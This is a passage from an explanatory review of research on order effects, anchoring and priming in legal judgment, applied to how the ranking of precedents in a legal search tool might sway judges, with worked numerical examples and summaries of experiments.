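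The example assumes that the judge reads both cases equally carefully, which is doubtful for a ranked list. Suppose the judge skims the second case, so that it has only 30% of its normal effect. The final belief is then 0.66 if the tenant's case came first and 0.34 if the landlord's did, so the first case has more influence. With these numbers, recency gives way to primacy when the second case has less than 62.5% of its normal effect. The model can therefore predict either result, depending on how quickly the judge's attention falls as they move down the list.

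When the judge forms an opinion also matters. Qiao and Lagnado, in *Speak Last and Step-by-Step*, explain that for short, simple tasks, Hogarth and Einhorn expected later items to have more influence (recency) when people give a judgment after each item, but earlier items to have more influence (primacy) when they give one judgment at the end. For complex tasks such as legal judgments, they expected recency in both situations, because people struggle to hold everything in mind until the end and so update their opinion as they go.

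The story model of Nancy Pennington and Reid Hastie makes a different prediction about judgments made at the end. *Diverging Decisions?* explains that, in this model, jurors build a narrative out of the evidence and choose the verdict that fits it best. Because they consider whether the whole story makes sense, it should make little difference which side presented its evidence first. Order can still matter if it makes the story easier or harder to put together. In one study, mock jurors' decisions matched the evidence more closely when they received it in chronological order than when it was grouped by legal issue.

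Qiao and Lagnado's own experiments on criminal evidence fit the story model better on this point, since later evidence had more influence only when people judged step by step. But the model describes how people reconstruct a single set of events, and ten precedents involve ten separate disputes. It may apply more to the judge's picture of what happened in the mouldy flat than to the search results.

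Coherence-based reasoning, associated with the legal scholar Dan Simon, is the account that most favors the first case listed. On this view, the materials shape the judge's leaning, and the leaning shapes how the judge interprets the materials, until the two fit together. For example, a judge who already leans towards the tenant will find more reasons to distinguish the landlord's case. This gives early cases more influence if one of them creates a leaning, but order has little or no effect if the judge keeps an open mind until the end.

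In the belief-adjustment account, a strong first impression makes a contrary case more influential, while in the coherence account it makes that case easier to explain away. Researchers could test this by asking judges how closely the landlord's case resembles the dispute. The coherence account predicts lower ratings from judges who have just read a persuasive case for the tenant.

### Does rank change opinions, or only reading?

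Web search experiments offer some evidence, although they involve members of the public and topics other than law. The best-known series began with *The search engine manipulation effect (SEME) and its possible impact* (2015), in which biased rankings shifted the voting preferences of undecided voters by 20% or more.

Epstein and colleagues later repeated the test with the 2015 British election, in three experiments with 3,600 participants from 39 countries. Everyone had access to the same 30 search results, spread over five pages. For one group, the results favoring David Cameron came first. For another, those favoring Ed Miliband came first, and for a third, the two sides alternated. In the groups with biased rankings and no warning, the number of people who said they would vote for the favored candidate rose by 39.0% after the search. A warning that the ranking was biased reduced the increase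 to 22.1%, and a more detailed warning reduced it to 13.8%. Only alternating the results removed the effect completely.

Because the set of results stayed the same, this was an order effect. But the first two pages of each biased list contained only results that favored one candidate, so a participant who opened four or five results from those pages would have read only one side. We can't tell from the experiment whether people gave more weight to higher results or simply read more of them. Participants also couldn't change the query, unlike the Chinese legal searchers, who did so repeatedly.

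In *This Is Not What We Ordered* (2021), Draws, Tintarev and colleagues tried to separate the two explanations. They gave 364 people with mild opinions a list of ten search results, five for each side of a question such as whether zoos should exist. In the most biased version, one side held ranks 1 to 5, as in the tenant and landlord example above, and in the least biased version the sides were mixed. About 70% of participants changed their opinion after the search, but the size of the change did not differ significantly between the rankings. The researchers calculated that the data were about 8.6 times as likely if the ranking had no effect as if it had one.

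Position bias was weaker than usual in this study. The share of participants who clicked on a result fell from about 55% at rank 1 to about 15% at rank 6 and below. In earlier studies, it fell to about 3% at rank 10. Participants had to spend at least two minutes on the page, which may have led them to look further down. An exploratory analysis suggested that people tended to adopt the majority view among the results they had examined. If so, order would matter mainly when it changes what people read.

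However, the main test measured how far people's opinions moved, not whether they moved towards the side at the top. Suppose that under the mixed ranking half the participants moved one point towards one side and half moved one point towards the other, while under the biased ranking everyone moved one point towards the top side. The average change would be one point in both groups, so the test would miss a large order effect. The study was also designed to detect moderate effects, so it could have missed a small one.

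A later experiment also suggests that the order of results affects people by changing what they read. In *Measuring and Addressing Indexical Bias in Information Retrieval* (2024), participants gave their opinion on a topic, saw up to ten results in either the most or the least biased order, and gave their opinion again. The bias of the ranking helped predict how their opinions changed only when they clicked through to the articles. This fits the Covid-19 experiment by Williams-Ceci and colleagues, in which participants clicked on higher-ranked results more often but did not trust them more.

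Epstein's group has continued to find large effects. Epstein and Li (2024), in *Can biased search results change people’s opinions about anything at all?*, tested 1,137 US residents on AI, fracking and whether people are born gay. The group concludes in *The Multiple Platforms Effect (MPE)* that biased results can shift opinions on non-political topics among people who haven't made up their minds. It also suggests that people trust the top results because most searches are for simple facts and the first result is usually right, and that they carry this habit over to questions that have no single answer. A judge could acquire the same habit by looking up statutes and known cases by name.

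These experiments give stronger evidence that rank affects what people read than that it affects how much weight they give to what they have read. The effect on reading may be smaller for judges because, unlike volunteers reading about zoos, they have a professional reason to read every case on a short list.

### What stands out in the material

Judges may also overlook things in material they have opened. In *Altering Attention in Adjudication*, Rachlinski, Wistrich and Guthrie argue that judges decide complex cases in rapid succession and can't attend equally to every part of each one, so the outcome may depend on which part stands out. In one of their four studies, judges gave shorter sentences when they received information about the cost of prison.

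Aharoni, Kleider-Offutt and colleagues (2022) report in *Nudges for Judges* that the sentences in that study, which involved a rape case, were about 30% shorter. They found a smaller effect in their own experiment. They asked 87 Minnesota state judges to sentence a fictitious robber, and gave half of them a list of likely harms of prison, including the cost to taxpayers and the burden on the man's family. Those judges chose 61.6 months on average, compared with 65.2 months for the others, a difference that only just reached statistical significance. Both groups agreed to the same extent that a sentence should take such harms into account, which suggests the list reminded judges of something they already cared about.

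Another study by Rachlinski and colleagues bears more directly on how one case affects another. Judges found an expert witness more credible when the lawyers also presented a second expert with similar but weaker credentials. A good precedent might likewise look better next to a poor one of the same kind. But the researchers added information in both this study and the sentencing studies, so these studies are better evidence for selection effects than for order effects. They don't show whether moving a case from sixth place to first would make it stand out enough to change a ruling.

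Making something stand out doesn't always change a reader's conclusions. In *Building a Better Lawyer*, Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues (2024) gave 206 US law students three legal complaints, the documents that start a lawsuit, and asked them factual questions about each. Some students saw a one-sentence summary written by a Thomson Reuters model, some saw highlighting on the words that had most influenced the summary, some saw both, and some neither.

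Students who had only highlighting took 941 seconds on average, about 30% less than the 1,338 seconds taken by students without AI help, with no measured loss of quality. The groups' average accuracy ranged from 85.4% to 87.7%, and highlighting did not affect the students' ratings of whether the plaintiff should win. Summaries alone saved no time, and students who had both aids were slower than those who had only highlighting. In a parallel study with the same participants, highlighting didn't change how they divided their time among the sections of a document.

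This is some evidence that software can emphasise parts of a document without distorting legal judgment. It is weaker evidence about ranked lists, because each student had the whole document open and had to find answers in it, while a judge can leave a low-ranking case unopened. The researchers also used only complaints for which two attorneys had approved the model's summary, so the results don't show what happens when the software emphasises the wrong passage. Their test could rule out a medium-sized difference in accuracy between groups, but not a small one.

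### From citations back to rankings

If time passes between the search and the ruling, the judge or a clerk has to recall the cases or look them up again. Epstein and colleagues note that people tend to remember the first and last items on a list best. Hastie and Park, as described by Bond, Carlson and colleagues (2006), argued that early information tends to have more influence when people form a judgment as information arrives, and late information when they judge later from memory. For simple tasks, this is the reverse of what Hogarth and Einhorn expected, so anyone testing for an order effect should check both ends of the list. Good notes should reduce the role of memory, but they can cover only the cases that somebody opened.

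The judge may cite the cases that make it through all these steps. If the tool uses citation counts to rank cases, a small initial advantage can grow. Suppose two equally good cases appear at ranks 1 and 6, with the same illustrative exposures as before. Half of the judges who notice either case open it, and one in five of those who open it cite it. In 1,000 searches, the first case gains 90 citations (1,000 × 0.90 × 0.5 × 0.2) and the second gains 20. The citation counts now look like strong evidence that the first case is more important, although the whole difference came from its place on the list.

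This loop is hypothetical, but there is evidence for parts of it. A randomised trial with Wikipedia articles on court decisions found that making cases more visible can increase how often judges cite them, though it didn't vary the order of the cases. Lawyers may slow the loop, because the side hurt by the top cases has a strong reason to find others and cite them in its brief. They will slow it less if they use the same tool as the judge.

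Engineers have studied a similar problem with clicks. *Unbiased Top-k Learning to Rank with Causal Likelihood Decomposition* (2022) explains that a ranking model that learns directly from clicks becomes biased, because clicks depend partly on whether users saw the item. One remedy is to divide the clicks at each rank by that rank's exposure. In the first example, out of 100 judges, 36 opened the weaker case at rank 1 and 18 opened the binding decision at rank 6. The correction gives 36 / 0.90 = 40 for the weaker case and 18 / 0.20 = 90 for the binding decision, which correctly moves ahead.

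The correction requires a reasonable estimate of exposure at each rank, and it works only if every rank has some chance of being seen. If the tool drops a case from the list, the case has no exposure and no clicks to correct. Citations are harder to correct than clicks, even for cases that stay on the list. A search tool can log the rank at which a judge opened a case, but a published judgment doesn't record whether the judge found a cited case at rank 1, at rank 6 or in a lawyer's brief.

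## How strong are anchoring and priming in legal decisions?

Many precedents include a number that a judge could reuse, such as a prison term or an award of damages. Psychologists have studied how such numbers influence people's estimates since 1974. That year, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune for volunteers and asked whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African was higher or lower than the number it showed. The volunteers then gave their own estimates. *Anchoring effect*, by Mussweiler, Englich and Strack, reports that those who had seen 65 answered 45% on average, and those who had seen 10 answered 25%.

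### Prosecutors' demands and loaded dice

The best-known courtroom experiments come from Germany, where prosecutors demand a specific sentence at the end of a trial. In 2001, Birte Englich and Thomas Mussweiler gave 19 trial judges a rape case with a demand of either 2 or 34 months. The judges said whether the demand was too high or too low, then chose a sentence. According to the teaching site InThinking, the average sentence was 18.8 months after the low demand and 28.7 months after the high one.

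Dividing the gap between the sentences by the gap between the demands measures the demand's influence. A judge who ignored the demand would score 0% and one who copied it would score 100%. Here the result is 9.9 / 32, or 31%. In another of the 2001 experiments, the judges had more than 15 years of experience on average and knew that the demand came from a computer science student. They still gave sentences almost 8 months longer after a demand of 34 months than after one of 12 months, an influence of about 36%.

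In *Playing dice with criminal sentences* (2006), Englich, Mussweiler and Fritz Strack tested whether a number would still have this effect if everyone knew it was meaningless. Englich (2006) describes the procedure in *Blind or Biased?*. Practising judges and prosecutors read about a woman who had stolen from a supermarket for the twelfth time. They learned from the instructions that the prosecutor's demand, either 3 or 9 months on probation, was random. Their sentences averaged about 4 months after the low demand and 6 after the high one, according to The Decision Lab's *Does Anchoring Work In The Courtroom?*.

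In the next experiment, participants set the prosecutor's demand themselves by rolling a pair of dice, which the researchers had loaded to show either 3 or 9, and writing the result on their questionnaire. Afterwards, 79% said the number was irrelevant to their decision, but those who rolled a 3 chose sentences of 5 months on average and those who rolled a 9 chose 8 months. The difference between the sentences was therefore 50% of the difference between the rolls. These averages come from an account by Kahneman, reproduced on Quotewise, which describes the participants as judges with more than 15 years on the bench. Englich's own review describes them as junior lawyers with some initial experience in criminal courts.

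All these experiments were small. *Anchoring Effect in Legal Decision-Making* (Bystranowski, Janik and colleagues, 2021) lists 16 participants for the one with the most experienced judges, 39 for the one with openly random demands and 52 for the one with dice. In *Combined Anchoring*, Imhoff and Nickolaus (2021) also object to asking participants whether a demand is too high or too low, which no judge has to decide in court. They note that anchoring can disappear without this question, as it did in a 2005 experiment by Englich. A judge reading a list of precedents isn't asked to make such a comparison either. However, across the legal studies, Bystranowski and colleagues found no significant difference between experiments with and without the question.

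Researchers have found similar effects in other countries and with less artificial numbers. In an American experiment, which the researchers summarise in Reason, some federal judges first ruled on a frivolous motion claiming that a serious injury case fell below the court's $75,000 minimum. They then awarded 29% less than judges who did not rule on the motion. *Can Judges Make Reliable Numeric Judgments?* (Rachlinski, Wistrich and Guthrie, 2015) reports studies with more than 600 trial judges in three countries. Judges awarded more when they knew of a legal cap on damages, and a plaintiff's mention of an award on a court TV show also influenced them.

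A number can also reach the judge through the lawyers. In 2005, Englich, Mussweiler and Strack asked defence lawyers what sentence they would recommend after a prosecutor demanded either 12 or 34 months. The lawyers recommended longer sentences after the higher demand, although none reported trying to accommodate the prosecutor. When the researchers showed the prosecution's and defence's demands to a second group of judges and prosecutors, most of the prosecutor's influence on the sentence came through the defence's demand. In the mould dispute, an award at the top of a search tool's list could similarly influence what the landlord's lawyer offers before the judge searches for anything.

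### The size of the effect

To compare experiments that measure months with experiments that measure dollars, researchers use Cohen's d:

d = (average in one group − average in the other group) / standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how much people within a group differ. For the 19 judges, it was 9.1 months after the low demand and 6.5 after the high one, or about 7.9 combined. Dividing the 9.9-month difference between the two groups' average sentences by 7.9 gives an effect size of 1.25. This is very large, since psychologists conventionally call 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

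Bystranowski and colleagues combined 93 results from 29 legal studies with 8,549 participants, about a quarter of whom were legal professionals or law students. The effect size (d) was 0.58 when people who saw an anchor were compared with a control group who saw none, and 0.91 when a high anchor was compared with a low one. We would expect the second figure to be higher because the two anchors pull answers in opposite directions. If the answers follow a bell curve, a d of 0.58 means that a random person who saw a high anchor gives a higher number than a random person from the control group 66% of the time, compared with 50% if the anchor had no effect.

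Bystranowski and colleagues also found signs of publication bias, which arises when studies with weak results are less likely to be published. Correcting for it reduced the two averages to 0.40 and 0.62. The uncorrected averages may also be slightly too high, judging by the transformed correlation, z, that the meta-analysis reports for each result. The usual formula converts the overall z values of 0.27 and 0.39 to d values of about 0.55 and 0.80. For the 19 judges, it converts a z of 0.62 to a d of about 1.3, but the meta-analysis lists 1.58.

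Legal training doesn't seem to protect people much against anchoring. In the studies with a control group, the average effect was 0.49 for professionals and 0.64 for laypeople, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Whether the anchor was relevant also made little difference. Relevant anchors, such as awards in similar cases, had an average effect of 0.59, compared with 0.52 for irrelevant or inadmissible ones.

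A much larger meta-analysis, *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* by Schley and Weingarten, covers 2,601 results from all fields. Its main estimate is 0.825 on Hedges' g, a version of d corrected for small samples, and the effect remains large after adjustments for publication bias. But the effect is weaker or absent when the anchor is random, describes a different quantity, or is incidental, meaning that people see it without comparing it to anything. An earlier version, *50 Years of Anchoring*, also reports a study of 1,968 participants, preregistered (planned on record in advance), which found that anchors describing a different quantity work less well. *Anchoring in economics*, a meta-analysis of 53 studies, found a moderate effect for prices, smaller than in early reports.

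The 52 participants in the famous dice experiment responded strongly to a random number, but the wider literature finds that random numbers have less influence. It would therefore be risky to use the dice result to estimate how much an irrelevant case on a search list would sway a judge. There is better evidence that numbers influence decisions when they plausibly bear on them, as awards in similar cases usually do.

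### Why a number pulls on a judgment

Tversky and Kahneman explained anchoring as insufficient adjustment. People start from the anchor, move towards a better answer and stop too soon, perhaps at the first value that seems acceptable. If so, people with less time should end up closer to the anchor. Röseler, Incerti and colleagues tested this in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* (2025), with four studies and 898 participants, and found no such effect. In two of the studies, which replaced the usual numerical answer with a visual scale or a choice between two options, anchoring disappeared.

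Mussweiler and Strack instead proposed that anchoring works through selective accessibility. On this account, a judge who hears a demand for 34 months considers whether 34 months could be right, and so thinks of facts that would justify it, such as the defendant's use of force. Those facts are then easier to recall when the judge chooses a sentence. Anchoring would therefore be a kind of priming, in which the number brings to mind facts that support one side of the case.

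The final experiment in *Playing dice with criminal sentences* tested this idea. Between rolling the dice and choosing a sentence, participants sorted words on a screen into incriminating and exculpatory arguments. They recognised the incriminating ones much faster if they had rolled the high number. Mussweiler and Strack also found that a number relating to the height of the Brandenburg Gate had less effect on estimates of its width than on estimates of its height. If the number alone were responsible, it should have affected both estimates equally.

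But Röseler and colleagues cite a 2019 paper in which Harris and others report failures to replicate one of the theory's key results. According to a competing theory, scale distortion, an anchor changes how people use a scale without changing what they believe. After reading about a $40,000 award, a judge might think the mould is no worse than before but now see $20,000 as a modest sum.

The theories differ on whether a number in a list of precedents can affect who wins. If selective accessibility is right, the $40,000 award could remind the judge of the worst facts about the flat and make the landlord seem more clearly liable. If scale distortion is right, the award should affect only how much the judge awards. A 1996 experiment by Chapman and Bornstein on injury claims provides some evidence for each theory. Englich reports that people who saw a higher demand thought it more likely that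 the defendant had caused the injury. Bystranowski and colleagues report that the higher demand raised awards without making the harm seem more severe.

### Which kinds of priming survive

Priming has a much worse replication record than ordinary anchoring. In 1996, John Bargh and colleagues reported that students walked more slowly down a corridor after working with words associated with old age. Stéphane Doyen and colleagues repeated the experiment with automatic timing in 2012 and found no effect. In another experiment, people did better in a quiz after thinking about professors than after thinking about football hooligans. A replication in 23 laboratories, published in 2018, found almost no difference.

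The reported effects of numbers that people barely notice have also failed to replicate. In a 2008 study by Critcher and Gilovich, people predicted a larger share of sales for a phone called P97 than for one called P17. According to a commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Is anchoring a reliable cognitive bias*, a much larger replication found no effect. In *Subliminal anchoring* (2005), Mussweiler and Englich reported that numbers shown too briefly to be consciously perceived could influence estimates. Röseler, Schütz and colleagues (2021), in *Evidence against subliminal anchoring*, tried to replicate this in two large preregistered studies and found no effect.

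Semantic priming, in which one word makes a related word easier to recognise, is the best-supported kind of priming. For example, people identify "nurse" as a word faster after reading "doctor". The effect is reliable but usually brief, and it concerns the speed of recognition, not decisions. Broader claims about priming and judgment are harder to assess. A meta-analysis by DeCoster and Claypool (2004) found that earlier information about personality traits can shift impressions of a person towards or away from that information. But it predates the failed replications, so unreliable studies may have inflated its averages.

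Unlike a student who sees a few words about old age, a judge who reads about a dishonest landlord knows what the case was about and has a reason to ask whether the next landlord was also dishonest. The failed replications therefore don't rule out that the first case affects how the judge sees the next. But they remove some of the evidence that might have made such an effect seem likely, so anyone who claims it exists needs to test it with legal material.

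### Two demands in either order

Most anchoring experiments change which number people see, so for a list of precedents they are evidence about the effect of which cases are included, rather than the order they appear in. Imhoff and Nickolaus tested whether order matters in a preregistered experiment that gave 475 German law students the same two demands in different orders.

The students read a file on a man who had killed his partner's lover by hitting him over the head with a bottle. The law allowed a wide range of sentences for manslaughter. The prosecution's and defence's demands were on opposite sides of one page, so the students couldn't see both at once but could turn back. The table shows the demands and the average sentences in months.

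| Prosecution demands | Defence demands | Sentence, prosecution first | Sentence, defence first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 105 | 75 | 89.5 | 87.9 |
| 153 | 75 | 102.9 | 102.6 |
| 153 | 27 | 84.7 | 85.8 |

Each extra month that the prosecution demanded added about 0.29 months to the sentence, and each extra month that the defence demanded added about 0.37. The order of the demands made no detectable difference. Averaged over the three pairs of demands, sentences were 0.2 months longer when the prosecution went first, with a margin of error of about 4.5 months. A small order effect is still possible, but one of six months or more is unlikely.

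In both the top and bottom rows of the table, the two demands average 90 months, so the students' average sentences were similar. But individual sentences varied much more when the demands were further apart. Imhoff and Nickolaus conclude that some students followed the higher demand and others the lower one. If judges treat awards in the same way, a list with one very high and one very low award could make their decisions less predictable without changing the average.

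Englich's review describes earlier experiments by Englich and Viola Rost that point the other way. In a rape case, sentences were lower when the defence's demand came first. In a shoplifting case, the size of the prosecutor's demand affected sentences only when the prosecutor went first. Imhoff and Nickolaus describe the manuscript reporting an order effect as unpublished. Their own study deserves more weight because it was large and preregistered, but it involved students and a hypothetical case. The students could look back at the first demand, so the study is better evidence about judges who take notes than about those who rely on memory.

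### Lists with numbers and lists without them

The anchors in these experiments were the parties' demands, whereas a search tool supplies numbers from earlier decisions. Feldman and colleagues (2016) came closer to this by using precedents as anchors. In one of their designs, the dispute concerned a song that sampled 8% of another song, and the precedent involved a sample of either 1% or 50%. The 50% precedent could influence the decision in either direction, because it may make the 8% sample look trivial (a contrast effect) or larger than it is (assimilation). In another experiment, on corporate law, participants answered with a number. Bystranowski and colleagues list 57 participants for that experiment and a difference of d = 0.89 between the high and low anchors.

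The influence of an earlier award isn't necessarily harmful. *From Meaning to Money* reports that meaningful numbers helped mock jurors choose awards that matched their own sense of how badly the plaintiff had suffered. Knowing what other tenants received for similar mould can also help a judge treat this tenant more consistently. The influence becomes a problem if the award changes because the tool left out comparable cases or listed the same cases in a different order.

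Suppose two comparable cases awarded $40,000 and $10,000, and a judge's own award moves by a third of any change in the average award the judge has read. The one-third figure is a rough assumption based on the experiments with prosecutors. If every judge reads both cases, the average is $25,000 in either order, so the order makes no difference. If 40% of judges read only the top case and the rest read both, the average across all judges is $31,000 when the higher award comes first and $19,000 when the lower one does. The order then changes the judges' own awards by an average of $4,000, a third of the $12,000 difference.

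Leaving a case out can matter more than changing the order. If the tool omits the $40,000 case at the top of the list, every judge reads only the $10,000 case. The average award they have read falls from $31,000 to $10,000, and their own awards fall by $7,000. Unlike the order effect, this effect would remain even if every judge read the whole list.

Real lists may contain eight or more awards, and there is little evidence on how people respond to that many. In the studies with a control group, a single competing number reduced the average effect of the main anchor from 0.63 to 0.40. The comparisons of high and low anchors did not show this reduction, and only two of them involved a larger set of numbers. A long list might weaken the effect of any one award, or judges might pick out the award from the most similar case.

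This research supports a much weaker prediction when the listed precedents contain no numbers. If the judge has to decide only whether the tenant broke the lease, there is no sentence or award to serve as an anchor, so the effect sizes of d = 0.58 and d = 0.91 don't apply to the outcome. The first case in the list might still make certain facts or arguments easier to bring to mind, as selective accessibility suggests. But the evidence for that theory is mixed, and research on the reliable forms of priming doesn't show that such an effect would last until the ruling or change who wins.

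## Does the order of evidence or of cases change legal judgments?

Researchers have tested order effects in law most directly by varying the order of evidence in criminal cases, as Bessis and colleagues did with language models. Recent experiments with people mostly find a recency effect, meaning that later evidence has more influence. A few studies have looked at the order of whole cases, which is closer to a list of precedents, but their results differ even on the direction of the effect.

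### Evidence within one case

Enescu and Kuhn (2012) sent a filmed mock trial to all 1,831 criminal judges in Switzerland. Only 208 (11%) answered, and about half of those were lay judges, who have no legal training. In the 20-minute film, a driver was accused of injuring a motorcyclist through negligence. A forensic expert testified that paint samples from the car and the motorcycle matched, a friend gave the driver an alibi, and a teacher who didn't know the driver remembered a car of a different colour. Enescu and Kuhn used six versions of the film, one for each possible order of the three witnesses, and asked judges to watch it only once.

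The judges convicted significantly less often when the teacher testified last. They also rated how strongly each witness's testimony pointed to guilt or innocence, but Enescu and Kuhn found no association between these ratings and the effect of a witness's position. So asking judges which evidence mattered to them may not reveal an order effect. Between 24 and 42 judges answered for each version, so the conviction rate for any one version could be off by 15 to 20 percentage points from chance alone.

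In Germany, the defendant has the last word at trial, while in US federal trials the prosecution may reply to the defence's closing argument. Engel, Glöckner and Timme (2017), in *Defendant Should Have the Last Word*, tested whether this difference in order could matter by varying the order of the evidence. Their participants acted as jurors and decided whether an employee had stolen money from a company safe. They could see each piece of evidence only once.

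The second of their two studies had 332 participants and compared three orders. The table shows the results for participants who gave an opinion only at the end.

| Order of evidence | Average estimate that the employee was guilty | Share who convicted |
|---|---|---|
| Incriminating first, exonerating last | 54.0% | 28% |
| Mixed throughout | 64.5% | 41% |
| Exonerating first, incriminating last | 68.7% | 55% |

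The conviction rate nearly doubled between the top and bottom rows, although everyone saw the same evidence. The first study had 221 participants and compared only the orders in the top two rows. Its participants again gave lower estimates of guilt when the exonerating evidence came last, but the difference in convictions was small enough to be due to chance.

Conviction thresholds can explain why ratings and verdicts sometimes respond differently to order. Suppose a juror convicts only when at least 80% sure of guilt. If a new order raises the juror's estimate from 50% to 60%, the verdict stays the same, but a rise from 75% to 85% changes it. The same average change in ratings can therefore change many verdicts or none, depending on how many jurors are close to their threshold.

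In *Law and order effects*, Maegherman, Ask and colleagues also found a recency effect, meaning that later evidence had more influence, in ratings of guilt but not in verdicts. They gave 407 law students a case about a murdered taxi driver, followed by four pieces of evidence in two pairs. Students who saw the incriminating pair last rated the likelihood of guilt at 52.5 out of 100 on average, compared with 42.3 for those who saw the exonerating pair last (d = 0.42). The researchers had expected earlier evidence to have more influence, because people tend to hold on to their first beliefs. The order had no significant effect on whether students would convict (p = 0.46), but each group had only about 70 students, so the study could easily have missed a difference of ten percentage points in convictions.

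Mixing the evidence may not have removed the effect. Two other groups saw one incriminating and one exonerating item in each pair. Those whose last item was incriminating gave a final rating of 54.6, and those whose last item was exonerating gave 42.7. Maegherman and colleagues combined these groups for their main tests, but with about 70 students in each, chance would rarely produce a 12-point gap. If precedents work the same way, alternating the tenant's and landlord's cases could still favor the side whose case the judge reads last.

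Some older experiments found instead that what came first had more influence. Enescu and Kuhn describe a 1982 mock rape trial in which jurors acquitted more often when the strongest defence witnesses came first and the prosecution's witnesses followed immediately. With an overnight break between the two sides, the side that came last had the advantage, perhaps because jurors had forgotten some of what they heard the day before. A judge who reads over several days might likewise be influenced more by what they read last.

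### Evaluation bias

Most of these participants were students or members of the public. For *Order Effects and the Evaluation Bias in Legal Decision Making* (2025), Wojciechowski, White and colleagues recruited 40 judges, 18 prosecutors, 22 attorneys and 40 people without legal training in Poland. Each participant read summaries of six real criminal cases at home. Every summary had an incriminating half and an exonerating half, and participants rated the defendant's guilt from 1 to 10 after reading both.

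Ratings were higher when the incriminating half came last. On a converted scale from 0 to 1, the average gap between the two orders was 0.14 for judges, 0.12 for prosecutors, 0.08 for attorneys and 0.21 for laypeople. For the judges, this is a little more than one point on the original scale. The effect was smaller among the professionals than among laypeople, but the differences between groups weren't quite statistically significant (p = 0.07). The participants didn't give verdicts, so we can't tell whether any judge would have convicted in one order and acquitted in the other.

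For three of the six cases, participants also rated guilt after the first half. The researchers used these early ratings to test for evaluation bias, in which people judge an item more extremely if they have rated an earlier, opposing item than if they have only read it. Suppose two judges read a precedent for the tenant and then one for the landlord, but only one judge writes down how strong the tenant's position is before opening the second case. If evaluation bias affects precedents, that judge will lean further towards the landlord than the other.

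The early rating made final ratings more extreme, in the direction of the second half (p = 0.004). Wojciechowski and colleagues report the bias for all four groups because they found no significant difference between the groups. This is weaker evidence than finding the bias in each group separately, which would be hard with only 18 prosecutors. The pattern for judges and laypeople also looked different from that for prosecutors and attorneys.

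The prediction came from a model that borrows the mathematics of quantum theory, without the physics. The model represents a belief as an arrow, with guilt and innocence as two directions at right angles. If the arrow is at an angle θ from the guilt direction,

P(innocent) = sin²θ

New evidence turns the arrow, and a rating makes it jump to the direction of the answer given. Suppose guilt is at 0°, the incriminating half leaves the arrow at −20°, and the exonerating half turns it 60° towards innocence. Without an early rating, the arrow ends at 40°, and the probability of innocence is 0.41. If the reader answers "guilty" before the exonerating half, the arrow jumps to 0° and ends at 60°, which raises the probability to 0.75. But if the incriminating half leaves the arrow at +20°, the same early answer lowers the probability from 0.97 to 0.75. The model therefore predicts evaluation bias in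 general only with further assumptions.

Engel and colleagues found no sign of evaluation bias. They asked some participants halfway through which verdict they were leaning towards. In the second study, the gap in convictions between the two one-sided orders was 25 percentage points among those who were asked and 27 among those who weren't. Evaluation bias should have made the gap larger among those who were asked. A choice between two verdicts may work differently from a rating out of ten, but so far the evidence for recency is much stronger than the evidence for evaluation bias.

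The Polish participants also worked unsupervised, so some may not have read the two halves in the intended order. In a supervised follow-up with psychology students, both effects appeared in the first round. Three weeks later, when many students recognised the cases, only the recency effect appeared again.

### One case after another

*Case Order Effects in Legal Decision-Making* reports five studies with 1,023 participants, nearly all of them laypeople. Three tested whether considering one case affects the decision in the next.

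In the first study, 199 people imagined being a judge and decided two cases in random order. In both, a patient wanted to end his life in the hospital so that doctors could transplant his organs, and the question was whether this was lawful. The patient had multiple sclerosis in one case and long-term depression in the other.

The second study, with about 200 people acting as jurors, was based on an English murder trial of 1884. In both cases, three starving sailors are adrift in a lifeboat. In the "apprentice" case, the captain and the mate secretly agree to kill the apprentice and eat him. In the "captain" case, all three draw lots, and the captain loses and lets the others kill him. Participants gave a verdict and rated how reasonable the defence of necessity was.

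| Case | Granted or acquitted, when first | Granted or acquitted, when second | Average rating (0–100), when first | Average rating, when second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple sclerosis | 62% | 39% | 57.9 | 43.4 |
| Depression | 21% | 9% | 32.8 | 27.2 |
| Captain | 63% | 52% | 69.3 | 64.4 |
| Apprentice | 29% | 18% | 51.5 | 36.2 |

In each pair, order significantly changed the average rating of only one case. People rated the multiple sclerosis case less acceptable after the depression case (d = 0.43). This is assimilation, because people already disapproved of the depression case. The apprentice case was rated less reasonable after the captain case (d = 0.51), which is a contrast effect, because most people sympathised with the sailors who drew lots.

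The effect on verdicts is less clear. Most people who saw the multiple sclerosis application first granted it, while most who saw it second refused it. Convictions in the apprentice case rose from 71% to 82%, but this could be due to chance (p = 0.07), and convictions rose by about as much in the captain case, which was supposed to be stable. A third study, with 300 people, found a stronger effect, though it didn't reverse the order of the cases. Of the people who saw only the apprentice case, 71% convicted, compared with 92% of those who decided the captain case first.

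The article suggests that one case may help people notice something they would otherwise miss in another. For example, the captain case shows that the sailors could have drawn lots. But when a prosecutor made this point in the third study, only 75% convicted. In the fourth study, 72% of students convicted, whether they had discussed the apprentice case in small groups or considered it alone.

Another possible explanation is that people become stricter after their first decision, since all four cases in the table did worse when they came second, in both decisions and ratings. Researchers could test this by giving some participants an unrelated case first, such as a dispute about a garden fence. If the apprentice case did just as badly after that, a contrast effect would not be needed to explain the result.

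Participants decided the first case before seeing the second. The studies therefore compare people who know about another case with people who don't, so the result is partly a selection effect. A judge with two precedents can read both before deciding. To test for an order effect here, researchers would have to show everyone both precedents, in different orders, and then ask for a ruling in a third case.

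### Real sentences after a murder case

*Judicial Scarring* (Srinivasan, 2023) examined 117,915 sentences that 56 judges in Cook County, Illinois, gave for crimes other than first-degree murder between 2011 and 2022. In the ten days after sentencing someone for first-degree murder, judges gave other defendants sentences 97 days longer, or 13% of the average sentence of 756 days.

To estimate the effect, Srinivasan looked at murder sentencings where the judge had not sentenced another murderer in the previous 100 days. The method compares the change in that judge's other sentences with the change for judges in the same courthouse who had no murder sentencing around that time:

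effect = (after − before, for the murder judge) − (after − before, for the other judges)

The subtraction removes changes that affected the whole courthouse, such as a local rise in crime. The estimates also account for the class of the charge and the defendant's age, sex and race. The increase mostly faded within about 40 days. It was 186 days larger for defendants of the same race as the murderer than for other defendants, which suggests that judges were harsher on people who reminded them of the murderer.

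If a murder sentencing led judges to give longer prison terms in the cases just after it, that is assimilation in actual sentences. The long murder sentence may have acted as an anchor, but the crime may also have made the judge angry or afraid, or changed the judge's view of how common violence is. Part of the increase may not be bias, because the share of serious felonies among these judges' cases was about two percentage points higher just after a murder sentencing. The analysis adjusts for the class of felony, but not for unrecorded differences in severity within a class.

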